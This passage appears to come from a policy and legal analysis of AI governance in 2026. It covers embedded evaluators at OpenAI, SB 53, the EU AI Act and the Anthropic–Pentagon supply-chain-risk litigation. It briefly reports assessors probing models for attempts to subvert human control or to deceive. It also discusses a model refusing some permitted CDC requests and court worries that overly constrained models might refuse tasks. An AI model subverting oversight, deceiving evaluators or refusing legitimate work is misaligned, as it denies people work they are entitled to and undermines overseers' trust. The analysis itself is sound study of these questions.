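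OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. The team's access is limited to an agreed scope, though it may explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

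NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is vague enough to make OpenAI's claim plausible. OpenAI may yet widen the access, so it is too early to say that it has broken Altman's promise. If it doesn't, it will have replaced a specific promise with a vaguer one without announcing the change, which is harder to notice than a revised framework.

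### From industry practice to law

A national court can give an industry's habits legal weight. In the classic American case, two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. The owners could say that most of the industry did not supply radios either.

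In 1932 a federal appeals court held them liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Receivers were cheap and reliable, and a tug with a long tow was especially vulnerable to storms. Hand held that courts decide what care requires, whatever the industry does.

Applied to AI, the case means a company can't defend itself just by showing that no other lab ran a particular test. Common practice is still evidence, and it can count against a company that skips what its rivals do. If every other major lab tested its models for the ability to break into computer networks, a company that didn't would have trouble convincing a jury that it had been careful. Negligence law has no equivalent of *opinio juris*, so the court would not need to find that the labs felt obliged to test.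 Even a habit that companies adopted for convenience can help show that a precaution was affordable.

California regulates this conduct more directly through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or on the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

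Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own safety framework violates the law, but the company remains largely free to decide what the framework requires. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

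The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to fulfil them. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write a framework, assess each model's serious risks before putting it on the market, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. Much of this resembles what the leading labs had already promised in Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

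The code also judges many precautions against the state of the art, so a safeguard that one leading lab adopts voluntarily can raise what regulators expect of the others. Companies send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases, so the regulator may soon know much more than the public about whether companies keep their promises.

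## Who sets the limits when companies sell AI to armed forces

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) points out that a European lab refusing a military use would therefore have to rely on its contract. American labs also set their limits through contracts and usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. Several labs have relaxed these policies since 2024. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic after the company refused to drop its last two limits.

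### From bans to exceptions

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with a Pentagon research agency to secure open-source software. By the end of that year, it had agreed to work with Anduril, an arms company, on defences against drones.

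In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

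Both companies changed their declared rules openly, so neither broke a rule still in force. By 2025 the other leading American labs were also working with the military or trying to, and had little reason to criticise Google. If the labs ever shared a norm against all military work, it no longer existed by then.

Anthropic never had such a ban during its work for the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

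The first exclusion is narrow. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes an autonomous use as one in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that the criteria for an attack are met and launches the strike. An officer who asks Claude to rank targets and then chooses one would not be using it autonomously. The exclusions were also only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

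The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. So the rule in practice at that time was that a supplier could exclude some lawful uses and keep the government's business.

### The dispute of 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

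On 3 January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports in February said the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir, a defence contractor, but nobody has made public what Claude did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

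The raid is poor evidence that Anthropic tried to control an operation. An executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude, but the record doesn't show whether the question concerned law, ethics or the model's reliability. The Pentagon didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use. Before the Pentagon punished the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials there that Anthropic had no objection. But the question to the contractor worried officials, who wondered what the company might do during the next operation.

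Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he might use to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

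Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The campaign against Iran, in which the military reportedly used Claude to help select targets, began a day later.

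On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic the next day, under two different statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations and said that decisions about the armed forces belong to the president and the American people. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the same case more calmly, arguing that officials who conduct a war answer to the president and the public, while a supplier doesn't. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology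 creates a risk to operations, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

The Pentagon had practical worries too. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. If that is right, an officer facing an urgent decision might have had to wait for the company's answer. Anthropic also trains Claude to decline some tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some of its requests, though Anthropic helped fix the problem.

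Officials couldn't easily rule out hidden restrictions in a new version either. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon couldn't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The concern is serious, but it would apply to any supplier, including one that had agreed to allow every lawful use.

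Anthropic defended the two exclusions on different grounds. It said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, the government might lawfully hold many separate records about a person that become intrusive only when a model combines them.

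The first exclusion therefore rests partly on a judgment that models are not yet capable enough, so Anthropic could drop it without contradicting itself once they improve. The second depends less on how well Claude works, since a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier. An observer who treated the two as a single "red line" would miss this difference.

Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree. The Pentagon could reply that changing suppliers takes months it can't spare during a war. That is a reason to plan a replacement early, but it doesn't by itself justify barring the supplier from future contracts.

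### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. These terms sounded much like the ones the Pentagon had just refused to give Anthropic.

The clauses OpenAI published are weaker. They allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They bar the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each target, OpenAI's clause might allow its model to direct a weapon that chose its own targets, while Anthropic's exclusion would not.

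OpenAI said its contract fixed these standards as they stood when it signed, so a later policy change wouldn't loosen them. The published text cites the directive by its 2023 date, which gives this claim some support, but it doesn't clearly exclude newer versions.

After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance clause in early March by adding language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. American agencies can often buy such data lawfully, so the new language may restrict the Pentagon more than the law does. But it also refers to applicable law, and lawyers could disagree about whether it forbids anything that the law permits.

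OpenAI also relied on technical measures. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve employees with security clearances. If so, OpenAI may have more practical power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic, which had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater".

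Google reportedly agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose on classified work. According to press accounts, the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and describes the models as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A statement of intended use is weaker than a prohibition, because a buyer who uses the product differently might not breach the contract. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, before the deadline for Anthropic.

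The published excerpts and leaks don't show the whole of any of these agreements. An unpublished clause could strengthen the limits or cancel them.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. The 2010 statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The 2018 definition is broader, and much of the disagreement between the courts comes from this difference.

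Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin held that the 2010 statute targets covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also not explained, as the statute requires, which less drastic measures it had considered. The government no longer defended Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque model.

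Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act and Michael's email of 4 March made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Lin accepted, though, that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier.

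The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's operation by training restrictions into it. Its good intentions didn't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote off switch, but the majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic shapes in training.

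According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also worried that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. This answers the objection that Anthropic couldn't interfere remotely, since a model could refuse a task by itself. It is less clear why excluding Anthropic was the only remedy, since the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and could decline to install one that refused too much.

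Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

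The two courts also disagreed about what the government had punished. Katsas thought the timing showed that it was Anthropic's refusal. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, because the exclusions had also been in place for two years without trouble and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

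If Katsas is right, the Pentagon enforced a rule that suppliers must allow every lawful use. Lin's account implies that the rule was not to embarrass the Pentagon, in which case a company that refused quietly might have kept its exclusions or lost only the contract. Michael's memo supports both accounts, because he cited Anthropic's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The best test would be a supplier that refused the same terms privately, but outsiders would probably never hear of it.

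The rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. Lin's decision blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from other dealings with Anthropic, while the appeals court's keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

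The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is a small basis for a prediction. A victory for Anthropic might change little for Claude's place in the Pentagon. Constantin reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September, and no court has ordered it to move that work back.

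### Three readings of the dispute

An observer could draw three different rules from this record, and later contracts should help to tell them apart.

| Reading | Terms of later contracts | If the Pentagon loosens its policy on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers alone set the limits, within the law | Any lawful use, with no further limits that bind the buyer | Suppliers go along with the change |
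| Most suppliers keep the two exclusions in a softer form | Similar clauses on weapons and surveillance, even from new suppliers | Suppliers object or ask for stricter terms |
| No rule has settled | Terms that vary with the supplier's bargaining power and the administration | Some suppliers object and others don't |

The first reading fits Hegseth's order, the designation and the basic terms that OpenAI and Google accepted. In June a presidential memo went further and barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. The main evidence against this reading is that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's exclusions for two years, kept negotiating over them after the deadline, and agreed to a surveillance clause with OpenAI that may be stricter than the law.

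The second reading explains why OpenAI and Google wanted language on the same two subjects as Anthropic. A company that thought the buyer alone should decide would not need to mention either. But they could also have wanted the language to reassure employees and the public. The weapons clauses add little to Pentagon policy, and OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's punishment. If suppliers had shared a strict rule, at least one other company would probably have refused too.

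OpenAI's weapons clause offers an unusually good test of which reading is right. If the Pentagon replaced its 2023 directive with a looser one, OpenAI would have to decide whether to insist on the old standard, as it has said it can. Insisting would be strong evidence for the second reading, because OpenAI would have to give something up to do it. If OpenAI said nothing, the clause would seem to just describe the buyer's own rule.

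The first reading is the best guide to the terms of new Pentagon contracts, at least under the present administration, but a much weaker guide to what suppliers think is right. After March, every supplier knew that refusing could bring a designation, so suppliers may have agreed to "any lawful use" only out of fear. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members worried about similar treatment. OpenAI said that the Pentagon should not have designated Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. People in the industry who criticise the designation probably don't see it as the proper enforcement of a rule they share.

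The two sides agreed on more than the dispute suggests. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere, and Lin held that it was free to. Hegseth may not have accepted that a supplier can decline to sell. The main sign of this is his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which he didn't carry out. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier as well as end its contract. There is no settled rule on that question, and the third reading is the most accurate there.

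The third reading is also the easiest to defend, because almost any mixture of contracts would fit it. An observer should abandon it if several administrations and most suppliers adopt the same terms, and if suppliers treat those terms as proper even when they have other customers and little to fear.

### From a supplier's refusal to state practice

Anthropic's refusal can't count towards customary international law, but the American government's response is state practice. Hegseth's order set out how officials should buy AI, the designation excluded a supplier, and the two courts ruled on the government's actions. If the Pentagon had let the contract lapse without comment, outsiders would have learned much less. The lawsuits also put on record emails and memos that governments normally keep private.

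This practice concerns who may limit a government's lawful use of a product. It contributes little to a rule on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon demanded only lawful uses and left open which uses are lawful. Both courts applied American statutes and the US Constitution, and neither decided whether international law allows or requires a supplier's limits. The record therefore contains almost no *opinio juris* (acceptance as law) on supplier limits or autonomous weapons. The practice also carries less weight because it is inconsistent: the Pentagon changed its position in 2026, and the courts disagreed about parts of its response.

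Even a perfectly consistent American record would not establish a general practice, because it would cover only one state. Little public evidence shows how other governments that buy or produce military AI treat a supplier that refuses. Mistral, a French lab, has been building models for defence, so the French government may not have faced a refusal. Chinese labs may have no practical way to refuse, or may never have been asked in public.

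Other governments' silence about the dispute doesn't help show whether they accept the American position either. An American contract with an American company doesn't usually affect other states' legal rights, so they had no reason to protest. They would have a reason if the United States told a foreign lab to remove its limits, or punished a foreign company for keeping them. Their response would then be much better evidence.
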